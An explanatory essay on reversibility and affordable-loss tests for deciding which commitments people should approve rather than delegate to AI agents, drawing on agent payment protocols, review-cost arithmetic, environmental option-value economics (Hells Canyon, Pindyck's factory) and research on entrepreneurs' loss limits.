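# Reversibility and Affordable Loss as Tests for Which Commitments People Should Decide

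## The two tests and the ways a decision can be shared between person and machine

Some decisions commit money, time or goods that nobody can get back. Two tests help to settle whether a person should make such a decision or can leave it to a machine. The reversibility test is whether the decision-maker can withdraw the commitment at an acceptable cost. The affordable loss test is whether whoever bears the loss could withstand it if the commitment went wrong. Economists, students of entrepreneurship, company managers and trading firms arrived at versions of these tests largely independently. Designers of AI agents now use both. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks of several steps, such as finding, ordering and paying for a product.

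Suppose a small company asks such an agent to book $10,000 worth of hotel rooms for a staff meeting, and the agent books the wrong week. If the rooms were booked at the refundable rate, the hotel returns 90% of the price as long as the company cancels at least a week ahead; at the non-refundable rate, it returns nothing. (A real hotel would charge less for the non-refundable rate, but the price is the same here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

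If the company cancels a booking at the refundable rate, the hotel keeps $1,000 and somebody spends half an hour on the phone. These losses are the withdrawal cost, which is the money, time and harm involved in leaving a commitment. A booking at the non-refundable rate is an irreversible commitment, a use of resources that the company cannot take back, or can take back only by losing close to the whole stake. Such a commitment also destroys the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

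Even a non-refundable booking may not cost the company the full price. If another group takes over the rooms for $4,000, the company loses $6,000. The residual loss is what remains after every available recovery, refund and repair. If a share r of a stake S is recoverable, the residual loss is S(1 − r). *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses the same quantity to price AI agents' actions.

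Affordable loss, by contrast, depends on the company making the booking. It is the most that a person or organisation is able and willing to lose on a course of action, set without forecasting the gain. The idea comes from research on entrepreneurs, where Martina (2019) distinguishes the ability to lose from the willingness to lose. A firm with $2 million in the bank and a sole trader with $8,000 face the same residual loss on the non-refundable rooms, but only the firm can pay it.

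Payment engineers have already encountered this distinction. An early version of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, includes a sample order for "some cool red shoes in my size". The order has an expiry date, needs no further confirmation from the buyer, and requires that the shoes be refundable. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. But no one is ready* (2026) reports that a conference panel in June 2026 agreed that customers still cannot easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because of security protocols and missing standards.

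### Reversible how far, by whom and until when

Most commitments fall somewhere between fully refundable and final. Mohammadi compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order to a supplier and a signed long-term contract, which leave very different losses once the buyer has tried every remedy. A buyer also can't judge from the price how reversible a purchase is. *What Rollback Doesn't Return*, an essay by the software vendor TinyFish, compares an air ticket with an email. If departure is more than a week away, the traveller has a full day to cancel the ticket without penalty, whatever the fare, while the sender of a free email has at most 30 seconds to undo it.

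Research on automated planning began with a yes-or-no definition, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea from this definition to reversibility as a matter of degree. The hotel booking is reversible under the yes-or-no definition, since cancelling it frees the room. But that definition leaves out what the sequence costs and who can carry it out. *Revisable by Design* (2026) accounts for cost by counting an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when compensation is prohibitively expensive.

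In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) consider who must undo an action, and set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever acted must already have the power to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An agent with permission to book but not to cancel fails the second condition, so the same reservation is reversible for the company's finance officer but not for the agent. If the hotel has meanwhile sold its last rooms for the right week, an outsider has acted, and cancelling the booking for the wrong week does not bring those rooms back.

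A refund is therefore different from an undo. Restoration returns the affected thing to its earlier state, while compensation makes up for the loss by other means. The hotel's $9,000 refund is compensation, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a nominal refund does not prove that all the consequences are bounded. If twenty employees have already bought train tickets for the wrong week, the residual loss is more than $1,000 whatever the hotel's terms.

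### Four roles for a person

The company's office manager could decide herself. The agent would collect hotels and prices, and she would choose and book. She would keep the decision authority, which is the right to make the commitment, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out.

She could instead approve what the agent proposes. The agent picks the hotel, fills in the dates and stops at an approval gate, a point it cannot pass until a person consents. This takes less of her time, but she sees one finished proposal and perhaps none of the alternatives.

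A third arrangement is a loss limit, where she caps losses or exposure in advance and the system enforces the cap. She never sees the individual booking. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate this way, by approving rules instead of each action. It proposes the same for agents, which would act within the limits, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain beyond it.

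Finally, she could review the agent's bookings afterwards, say every Monday. This role depends on reversibility more than the others do. During the cancellation period, she can pay $1,000 to cancel a booking for the wrong week. If the rate is non-refundable, she can prevent the next error but can't recover the money. She also needs the power to act on what she finds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers have authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back pending actions.

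A person can therefore hand over the work without handing over the authority, and people seem to treat the two separately. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, participants made separate judgments about how much work an agent should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 includes both approval and loss limits. A user who is present sees the exact purchase and signs it. A user who will be absent signs constraints beforehand. In one of the documentation's examples, the user tells the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The merchant and the payment provider then check the agent's finished purchase against the constraints. If the merchant cannot tell whether the purchase meets them, it can ask the user to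 come back and confirm.

The predefined constraints include merchants, items, amounts, a total budget and dates. They do not include refundability, which the earlier red-shoes order required, although the specification allows others to add it. The omission matters because a spending ceiling applies to the stake S, not the residual loss S(1 − r). A $10,000 ceiling allows both hotel rates, even though the company stands to lose ten times as much on one as on the other.

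### When review is worth its cost

Whether the manager's approval is worth having is partly a matter of arithmetic. The following model is only an illustration. Let p be the chance that the agent's booking is wrong, and q the chance that a booking is wrong and still gets past the reviewer, both as shares of all bookings. Let c be the cost of one review, in the reviewer's time and in delay. Without review the expected loss on a booking is p × S(1 − r). With review it is q × S(1 − r), plus c. So review pays when

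(p − q) × S(1 − r) > c.

Suppose a booking puts $10,000 at stake, the agent errs in 2% of bookings, a reviewer catches half of those errors (so q is 1%), and each review costs $25. On the refundable rate, with r = 0.9, the residual loss is $1,000 and review saves $10 on average, which is less than it costs. On the non-refundable rate, with r = 0, review saves $100 on average, four times its cost. Review breaks even at a residual loss of $2,500, or r = 0.75.

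*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent inequality for deciding when a person should check a figure that software has read from a financial document. The three-line proof is sound, but the paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the rule with real reviewers. It also lists factors the formula may need to account for, including differences in reviewers' skill, clustered errors, queues, and mistakes that reviewers introduce.

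The value of review depends heavily on q. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten, q is 1.8%. Reviewing the non-refundable booking then saves $20 and costs $25, so the company would do better without review, even though none of the stake can be recovered. A reviewer who approves everything saves nothing, however large the stake. An irreversible commitment therefore requires a person's decision only if that person is reasonably likely to notice a mistake.

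That likelihood can change with how many approvals a reviewer is asked to give. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. Requiring approval for trivial purchases may therefore weaken the review of serious ones. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, the range of achievable reliability depended on the assumed quality of human review, not on the agent's capability. Companies can measure that quality, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests doing so by planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

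The model also treats each booking as separate, which can make review look less useful than it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers another conceptual model, in which unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions. In that paper's example, the expected harm per action is 80% of the cost of review, so reviewing an action in isolation would cost more than the harm it could prevent. Because errors spread, however, the lowest-cost policy is to review about 92% of actions.

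### Where the affordable-loss test disagrees

The affordable-loss test is whether the residual loss S(1 − r) is greater than a limit B, the most that the company can afford and is willing to lose. With B at $5,000, the refundable booking is within the limit and the non-refundable one is over it. The review-cost model gives the same result, but only by coincidence, as two further bookings show.

| Booking | Error rate without and with review | Residual loss | Average saving from review | Is review worth $25? | Over the $5,000 limit? |
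|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% refundable | 2%, 1% | $1,000 | $10 | No | No |
| Non-refundable | 2%, 1% | $10,000 | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Non-refundable, reliable agent | 0.1%, 0.05% | $10,000 | $5 | No | Yes |
| 60% refundable, careless agent | 10%, 5% | $4,000 | $200 | Yes | No |

The two give different answers because B ignores probability. That is deliberate in its original setting, because an entrepreneur often has no feasible way to calculate an expected return, as *Causation and effectuation processes* (2017) explains, and so chooses by what she can afford to lose. This reason is weaker for an agent that makes thousands of similar bookings, since the company can estimate p from their record.

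The review-cost model has the opposite weakness because it uses only averages. If the company makes a thousand non-refundable bookings through the reliable agent, it should expect about one $10,000 mistake. Reviewing them all would cost $25,000 and save $5,000 on average. A large company can skip the reviews and absorb the loss. A sole trader with $8,000 in the bank could not cover the mistake, which may come on the first booking.

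However, approval does not make the loss affordable. A reviewer who catches half the errors still leaves the trader exposed to the other half. Taking the refundable rate or booking fewer rooms may be a better remedy. A person mostly adds authority here, because only someone with the right to do so should risk more than the business can bear.

It may also be unclear whose limit counts. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing on US rules, describes an agent that books a flight connection that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If the traveller and the agent's provider disagree over whether she authorised the booking, no statute settles the matter, and the answer depends on the facts. In some disputes over card purchases, the merchant bears the loss, and a limit based on the buyer's finances does not protect the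 merchant or the provider.

Engineers already combine the tests, though roughly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The guide lists making purchases as an example of an irreversible action, so the rule, read literally, requires the agent to escalate even a small, refundable purchase. SitePoint's *Designing Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems for Commerce Operations*, a trade article that builds on Amazon's distinction between one-way and two-way doors, goes by the cost of reversal and disregards the model's confidence, so it would treat careless and reliable agents alike.

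Under a more careful combination of the two tests, a person would review a commitment beforehand when review saves more than it costs, or when the residual loss exceeds what its bearer can afford. Other commitments would rely on limits set in advance and review afterwards. This criterion combines ideas from decision analysis, research on entrepreneurs and the engineering of agents, but it is not an established doctrine in any of those fields. It works only for losses that someone can express in money. Waghmare and Sufi keep an action's severity separate from its reversibility for a related reason: an action that allows full compensation later can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

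## A dam and a factory: why irreversible investments need a larger expected gain

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho, is the deepest gorge in North America. In the 1950s and 1960s, rival power suppliers wanted to dam a stretch of it at or near a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such dams, ruled in favour of one supplier. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commissioners to consider whether anyone should dam the river there at all. John Krutilla, an economist who thought an untouched canyon had economic value of its own, then testified as an expert.

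A dam would have been irreversible in two ways. Its owner could not recover the construction money, and nobody could restore the canyon after flooding it. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) concluded that the possibility of people repairing developed land, or of the land reverting to the wild, did not matter much for a flooded canyon.

The usual comparison favored the dam, which would have brought benefits of about $2.9 million a year. Fishing and hunting in the undammed canyon were worth about $895,000 in the first year, nearly half of it from 84,000 days of fishing valued at $5 a day. But this comparison assumes that the dam's benefits stay constant, and Fisher and colleagues expected them to shrink. A dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next-cheapest source of electricity, and that saving falls as other power stations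 improve. Demand for wilderness was also growing, and Hells Canyon could not be replaced.

The economists therefore worked out how much the canyon would have to be worth in its first year to match the dam over the long run. They converted future benefits into present values by scaling down later money at a discount rate of 9% a year. They assumed that demand for visits would grow by 10% a year at first, and that the amount visitors were willing to pay would grow by 5% a year. Each dollar of first-year recreation was then worth about $172 in present value, so the canyon had to yield only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam's present value of $13.8 million. The estimated first-year value was $895,000, eleven times that amount.

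This result depends heavily on the growth rates. The value of a day's fishing was also an informed guess, because nobody had systematically studied demand for recreation in the canyon. But across the growth and discount rates in the paper's main results, the required first-year benefit never exceeded about $147,000, a sixth of the estimate. Nobody built the dam, and in 1975 Congress made the canyon a national recreation area and barred new dams there.

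If a dam were reversible, the best plan might be to build it while its power was valuable and remove it once the wilderness was worth more. Fisher and colleagues argued that because removal was impossible, it could be right to leave the canyon alone even if a dam's current benefits exceeded its current costs. This argument holds even if the planner knows exactly how the benefits will change.

### What the chance to learn is worth

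A planner who does not know what a valley will be worth has a further reason to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry in separate work. If the planner replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and ignores that she will know more later, she will be too ready to develop the valley. The irreversibility effect is the extra caution that the prospect of learning justifies.

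Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the proof in *Option Value*, using notation that Michael Hanemann had introduced. The planner develops a share d₁ of the valley in the first of two periods and a share d₂ in the second. Each share is either 0 or 1. She cannot undo development, so choosing d₁ = 1 leaves her nothing to decide later. She knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁), but the second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on an unknown θ, such as whether a wild plant in the valley has a medical use. Both benefits include any benefits of preservation.

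If she leaves the valley alone at first and learns nothing, she must choose its later use on the basis of averages. The total value is

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]},

where E is the average over the possible values of θ and max is the larger of the two quantities in braces. If she learns θ before the second period, she can choose the better use in each case, and the total is

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

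The quasi-option value, V̂(0) − V∗(0), is the average amount a planner gains by learning before she decides again, if she has kept the valley undeveloped. It cannot be negative, because she could always ignore what she learned. If she develops the valley at once, the total is B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] whether or not she learns anything. A planner who ignores the possibility of learning therefore values development correctly but undervalues preservation.

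Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developed valley will yield 100 in the second period, while a preserved one will yield either 180 or nothing, with equal chance. Preservation yields 90 on average, so a planner who learns nothing more would develop the valley and receive 100. A planner who learns the value of preservation before choosing would preserve the valley in the good case and develop it in the bad one, for an average of 140. The difference, 40, is the quasi-option value. The planner should develop the valley in the first period only if that brings over 40 more in that period than preservation does.

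Fisher and Hanemann apply the method to a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to create corn that grows back every year. In this partly hypothetical example, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value is $328 million, so the planner should wait unless developing now brings at least that much more in current benefits than preservation, even though the expected future benefits of development are much higher.

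Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the prefix "quasi" was needed because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's aversion to risk. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes gains from learning before investing.

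The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out, however, that delay brings no gain if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the information comes from research that can proceed without development. If the planner could discover θ only by developing the valley, she would learn nothing by leaving it alone.

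### The factory

The same reasoning applies to a company's investments. A company that can invest now or later holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest. It resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck 1994) illustrates the idea with a widget factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) uses the same example with numbers half the size of those used here.

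The factory costs $1,600, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, it earns $200 at once and expects $200 in every later year. At 10% interest, $200 a year forever is worth $2,000 today. The total expected income is worth $2,200, which is $600 more than the factory costs. Under the standard net present value rule, which is to invest whenever the present value of expected income exceeds the cost, the company should build.

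Suppose the company waits a year. If the price rises, it pays $1,600 for a factory worth $3,300 and gains $1,700. If the price falls, the factory would be worth only $1,100, so the company does not build. A 50% chance of gaining $1,700 in a year is worth about $773 today, which is about $173 more than the gain from building now.

That $173 is the benefit of waiting minus its cost. Waiting costs about $55, because the company loses the first $200 of income but earns interest on the $1,600 for another year. The benefit comes entirely from the case where the price falls, because the company then avoids building a factory that would lose $500. Avoiding a 50% chance of that loss a year from now is worth about $227 today.

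The valley and factory problems share a structure, and Fisher argues that they are formally equivalent, but the two measures of the value of waiting can differ. Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting and learning over waiting without learning, which is $227 for the factory. Pindyck's measure is the gain from waiting over building now, which is $173. The OECD chapter also treats the two concepts as related but distinct, citing a formal proof from 2014.

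The argument for waiting holds only if the investment is irreversible and the company can still make it later. If the company had to build now or never, it should build, since $600 is better than nothing. Pindyck's examples of such a choice are a patent that is about to expire and a competitor that is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

When the company can wait, the factory has to be much cheaper to justify building now, with a break-even cost of about $1,283. At that cost, the expected income is worth 1.7 times the cost, whereas the net present value rule requires only that it exceed the cost.

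A company can pass the affordable loss test and still have a good reason to wait. If it builds now and the price falls, it ends up $400 worse off in present value. Pindyck points out that it could remove this risk by selling widgets in advance on a futures market. It would then be certain of gaining $600, but waiting is worth $773, so it should still wait.

### If the company could sell the factory

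In Pindyck's example, the company can never sell the factory. In the extension below, which is not his, the company can sell it after a year, once it knows the new price and before the factory earns anything more. The company would want to sell only if the price fell.

| Resale price after one year | Withdrawal cost | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 or less | $500 or more | $600 | $773 |
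| $1,300 | $300 | $691 | $773 |
| $1,440 | $160 | $755 | $773 |
| $1,480 | $120 | $773 | $773 |
| $1,600 | $0 | $827 | $773 |

A resale price below $1,100 makes no difference, because the company would rather keep a factory that still earns $100 a year. Above $1,100, building now becomes more attractive as the resale price rises, and it matches waiting at $1,480. The highest acceptable withdrawal cost is therefore $120, or 7.5% of the stake, so a 90% refund, like the one on the hotel booking, would not be quite enough.

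A year's delay costs the company about $60 in next year's money. If it builds now, there is a one in two chance that it will have to sell and bear the withdrawal cost. Building now is therefore better only if half the withdrawal cost is less than $60, which gives the limit of $120. If the chance of a price fall were one in five, the limit would be $300. More generally, the acceptable withdrawal cost is the cost of delay divided by the chance of having to withdraw. This calculation gives a figure for the "acceptable cost" in the reversibility test, at least when waiting would settle the uncertainty.

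McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, finds a similar pattern in a model where a project's income keeps changing. Resale value makes little difference to when a company should invest unless the project can be resold for close to its original cost. The best time to make a commitment can therefore be much the same whether half of it is recoverable or none.

### How far benefits should exceed costs

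In the factory example, all the uncertainty is gone after one year, but many investors never reach a point where everything is known. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) models a project whose value changes at random indefinitely, and calculates how far that value should exceed the project's cost before the investor goes ahead. The paper begins with the example of a canal through the Everglades, which would damage the park beyond repair, but the model is also meant for private investments.

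The threshold depends on the interest rate r, the expected growth rate of the project's value α, and the variance of that growth σ², which measures how unpredictable it is. The investor first finds the number ε, greater than 1, that satisfies

r = ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε.

The investor should then wait until benefits are ε/(ε − 1) times the cost. If the project's value has no expected growth and r and σ² are both 0.02, then ε is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost.

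| Variance σ² | 2% interest, no expected growth | 5% interest, no expected growth | 2% interest, value expected to fall 5% a year | 2% interest, value expected to fall 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| 0.10 | 4.27 | 2.62 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 9.39 | 4.79 | 3.34 | 1.58 |

McDonald and Siegel give 0.04 as the variance of a year's return on the stock market. A project that unpredictable would need benefits of 1.9 to 2.6 times its cost if its value had no expected growth. The required ratio is much lower if the project is losing value, because the investor then loses more by waiting. A risk that the opportunity will suddenly disappear also lowers the ratio, because it has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

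McDonald and Siegel calculated these results, which they call simulations, from the formula rather than from data on companies. The results apply to investors who can wait forever and do not mind risk. For investors who do mind risk, greater uncertainty can also reduce the value of the option to wait, so the pattern in the table may not hold.

### When waiting is the wrong answer

Fisher and Hanemann prove the basic result about learning only for a planner who must develop all of the valley or none of it, and say they cannot prove it in general. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information does not always favour a smaller irreversible first step. If a planner can choose how much to develop, and the first step changes later payoffs as well as later options, expecting to learn more may justify committing more at the start.

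A company has a reason to wait when it can invest or expand later, so it is also slightly misleading to say that irreversibility creates that reason. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) distinguishes this option from the option to sell what the company has bought. Being able to sell gives the company a reason to invest now, because it can get out if things go badly, and irreversibility removes that reason. A company that can both expand later and sell has reasons on each side, and the net effect could favour either investing or waiting.

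The ability to expand may be limited, perhaps because other firms are buying up the best land. In the factory example, if the company knows that the building cost will rise above $1,980 next year, an increase of about 24%, it should build now even though it can never sell the factory.

The most serious difficulty arises when delay itself causes irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider lakes that pollution has filled with algae. When a city stops discharging sewage into a lake, the algae decline slowly, because the nutrients that feed them recycle within the lake. Trout may never return, since a less desirable fish may have replaced them.

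Suppose the city must decide whether to build a treatment plant before anyone knows how close the lake is to irreversible damage. If it builds the plant and then learns that the lake was safe, it can stop treating the sewage, but if it waits and the trout disappear, treating the sewage later may not bring them back. The prospect of learning more can therefore strengthen the case for acting early. But the city can't recover the cost of the plant either, so it has to compare the loss from acting too soon with the loss from acting too late.

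Climate policy poses the same problem on a larger scale. The OECD chapter describes both the money governments spend on reducing emissions and the warming that occurs while they wait as irreversible losses. In such cases, a test of reversibility has to cover inaction as well as the policy, because the effects of either may be permanent.

There is also little evidence about how large quasi-option value usually is. The OECD chapter discusses a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A later survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The cost people attached to committing before they could learn more was over 75% of the total they would pay. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and their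 answers about one lake are weak evidence of the effect's size in other decisions.

### Who applies the threshold

A company can get much of the benefit of waiting without sophisticated mathematics. McDonald tested two rough rules on a range of simulated projects. Under one, a company invests only when it expects a return of at least 20% a year, and under the other, only when a project is worth at least 1.5 times its cost. The rules generally captured at least half the value of being able to wait, and often as much as 90%, because small errors in timing cost least when the option to wait is most valuable. Each rule did poorly in some cases. The 20% rule, for example, captured none of the value of waiting when a project's own discount rate was already 20%.

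A program could apply either rule, work out the acceptable withdrawal cost of the factory, or compare building a treatment plant now with building it next year. People may still have to supply some of the figures, but that is different from having the authority to make the commitment. For example, in their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann suggest measuring quasi-option value by asking the planner what she would pay for better information.

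These models also add up gains and losses as if one person received them all. In Hells Canyon, a dam would have benefited the power companies and their customers but harmed people who fished and hunted there. The calculation shows which choice has the larger total value, but not who should be able to impose a permanent loss on someone else. The commissioners' authority to decide came from the law. Irreversibility was a reason to require a larger gain from the dam, whether a person or a program applied that requirement. The case for having a person decide needs a further reason, such as better judgement or accountability to those who bear the loss.

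## A founder's first investment: risking only what one can afford to lose

The company in the factory example knew its two possible futures and the chance of each. Someone thinking of leaving a job to start a company rarely knows that much. Before Vidal Herrera started 1-800-AUTOPSY in 1988, no company performed autopsies on demand. Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2009), in *Affordable Loss*, use his company to show that a founder may have no sound basis for predicting sales. Such a founder can still work out the most they could lose, which is whatever they put into the company.

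Sarasvathy (2006), in *The Affordable Loss Principle*, a teaching note for business students, describes two ways to decide whether to quit a job and start a company. A would-be founder has $250,000 and believes her company needs $2 million and two years to break even. If she reasons from expected returns, she studies the market and concludes that she must raise another $1.75 million before she can quit. If she reasons from affordable loss, she asks whether she could bear the worst outcome, which is losing the $250,000 and the two years and having to look for a job again. If she can accept that, she quits and builds whatever company her means allow, with or without the other $1.75 million.

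### How experienced founders limit their losses

Saras Sarasvathy, who teaches business at the University of Virginia, drew the principle of affordable loss from a study in which experienced founders thought aloud as they made business decisions. As Rapp, Olbrich and Packard (2025) recount in *A logic of entrepreneurial action without judgment?*, the founders often started from what they already had, including their skills and contacts, and asked what they could make of it. The conventional view was that a founder picks a goal, predicts the returns and then looks for the best means of getting there. Sarasvathy called the founders' approach effectuation. Affordable loss is one of its five principles. The others are to begin with the means at hand, build the company with whoever commits to it, make use of surprises, and rely on what one can control instead of on predictions.

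The founders generally chose the cheapest option or found a way to do things at no cost to themselves. One advised, "Never take any risk if you can help it." In an earlier study, Sarasvathy and two colleagues compared entrepreneurs with bankers. The bankers picked projects with high predicted returns and trusted their analysis to limit potential losses. The entrepreneurs picked projects with lower but less variable predicted returns, then thought of more ways to increase them.

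These studies describe how experts think, but they can't show that limiting losses made anyone successful. Experts are people who have done well, so a sample of them leaves out founders who limited their losses and failed anyway. In later work with comparison groups, Dew and colleagues report that expert founders were significantly more likely than novices or experienced managers to pay attention to the downside and use affordable loss. That is better evidence that the habit comes with experience, though copying it might not help a novice.

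### Savings, windfalls, credit and time

In Dew and colleagues' account, a founder first estimates how much she is able to lose, and then how much of that she is willing to lose on a particular venture. The first estimate depends partly on what behavioural economists call mental accounting, in which people sort their money into separate accounts in their heads and are reluctant to move it between them. A founder may refuse to touch her pension, her children's college fund or the family home, yet spend an inheritance freely. Fred Smith started FedEx with an inheritance of $2 million and another $2 million that belonged to his sister.

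People who inherit money are more likely to start companies. One explanation is that they previously lacked the cash. Dew and colleagues suggest that a windfall also feels like money they can gamble with, so it raises their affordable loss more than the same sum in savings would. They propose an experiment in which one group receives a windfall and another has saved the same amount from its earnings. Both groups then decide how much to invest in entering a market. If only cash matters, they should invest similar amounts.

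Borrowing can also raise the limit on what a founder will risk. A credit card or a loan from a relative with no fixed repayment date separates the decision to spend from the unpleasantness of paying. A founder may also find it easier to risk two years of work than the equivalent in cash, because the value of time is vague and nobody can save it for later.

These habits may explain how founders set a limit, but they can also lead to a bad one. A founder who puts $30,000 of equipment on credit cards still owes $30,000 plus interest if the company fails, even if the purchase felt painless. If she gives up a salary of $80,000 for two years, she is $160,000 worse off before tax, even though no money has left her account. If her limit leaves out such costs, she could stay within it and still lose more than she can afford.

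A founder who sets her affordable loss at $200,000 and two years also commits to quitting, or at least seriously considering it, when either the money or the time runs out. Dew and colleagues expect this to protect founders from escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money into a failing project in the hope of rescuing it.

Their main example fits the theory only in part. Tom Fatjo, an accountant in Houston, borrowed $7,000 in 1970 to buy a garbage truck. For over a year he got up at 4 a.m. and collected garbage for two hours before going to the office. He then left accounting and founded Browning-Ferris, which became a billion-dollar waste company. Sarasvathy presents his decision as embodying affordable loss. The small loan and the year he kept his salary fit that description. But Fatjo also recalled promising himself to succeed in the garbage business "whatever it takes", which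 is the opposite of a loss limit. Dew and colleagues acknowledge that such fervour can end in financial ruin, and argue that a limit set beforehand can restrain it.

The paper offers four propositions for others to test. Founders who use affordable loss should be more likely to start a company and less likely to keep investing in one that is failing. They should also set a higher limit on what they can lose when the form of payment is painless, and when they count the loss in time rather than money. The paper supports these propositions with research on consumers and investors and with stories about well-known founders, but does not test them on founders directly.

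### Seven ventures in Curaçao

Martina looked more closely at how founders make the two estimates by studying seven ventures on the Caribbean island of Curaçao. The ventures included a music-streaming service, an iPad game, a mobile payment system and a mailbox that notified its owner by text message or email. Martina interviewed founders and some of their early employees and partners, and checked what they said against documents such as business plans and press releases.

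In the resulting model, a founder first asks which ventures she could build and then whether she wants to build this one. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, links the two questions. Founders in this model measure a possible loss against what they have now, not against what they hope to achieve, as in some other theories.

The founders also looked for ways to do more without risking more cash. The mailbox inventor got wood and help from an uncle who was a carpenter, and he made a sensor from two old cables because he could not afford to buy one. The team behind a budgeting app planned to rent its software platform from a supplier to avoid a large upfront payment. Affordable loss therefore influenced the design of these ventures as well as the decision to start them. A founder who can borrow or rent stands to lose less for the same chance of learning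 whether customers want a product.

Feelings also affected founders' decisions, sometimes to their disadvantage. The owner of a security business had heard that people were willing to invest but never approached them, and attributed this to having shut down emotionally. A founder's willingness to lose can therefore depend as much on how the founder feels at the time as on a considered view of the risk.

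Martina chose all seven ventures partly because their founders used affordable loss, so the study can't show how common this reasoning is or whether it works. Nobody else independently coded the interviews, and in three cases only the founder was interviewed. The outcomes were mixed. The game sold so poorly that its creator started again with another developer, and the mailbox never reached the market after a multinational postal company introduced a competing product. The budgeting team realised its app needed a large investment and turned to another project to raise the money. This last case comes closest to showing that affordable loss limited a founder's spending, because the team turned to the other project before it had spent the large sum.

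### Two ventures and one limit

In a hypothetical example, a founder is choosing between two ventures. Venture A costs $200,000 and pays $1 million with probability p. Venture B costs $20,000 and pays $100,000 with probability 0.3. If the venture she chooses fails, she loses everything she put in.

The expected gain from B is 0.3 × $100,000 − $20,000, or $10,000. The expected gain from A is p × $1,000,000 − $200,000, which is larger than $10,000 only if p is above 0.21.

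| Chance that A succeeds | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Choice by expected gain | Choice with a $30,000 loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −$10,000 | $10,000 | B | B |
| 0.21 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Either | B |
| 0.23 | $30,000 | $10,000 | A | B |
| 0.50 | $300,000 | $10,000 | A | B |
| 0.90 | $700,000 | $10,000 | A | B |

A founder who believes that A has a 23% chance of success expects three times as much from A as from B. If the true chance is 19%, A loses money on average. So she would need to know the odds of a company that does not yet exist to within a few percentage points. An error about B matters much less. If B's chance of success were anywhere between 20% and 40%, the chance of success at which A overtakes B would only vary between 20% and 22%.

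If she can afford to lose at most $30,000, she chooses B because A could cost her $200,000. She does not need to estimate p.

She might still find a way to pursue A. If she could raise the $200,000 and later resell the equipment and lease for at least 85% of what she paid, she would lose at most $30,000, which is within her limit. She could also put in $30,000 herself and find investors for the other $170,000. Or she could build a smaller version first, as Sarasvathy's experts would probably have tried to do.

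### Whose limit it is

As with the hotel rooms, we can't tell from the cost of venture A whether a particular founder could bear to lose that money. Sarasvathy points out that what a person can afford to lose also changes over their life. The founder in her example is almost 40, with children about to leave for college, and might have answered differently ten years earlier.

The limit still depends partly on the venture. In Martina's account, a founder's ability to lose money does not depend on the particular opportunity, but willingness to lose it does. Someone able to lose $30,000 might risk all of it on a company she has always wanted to run and only $5,000 on one that bores her.

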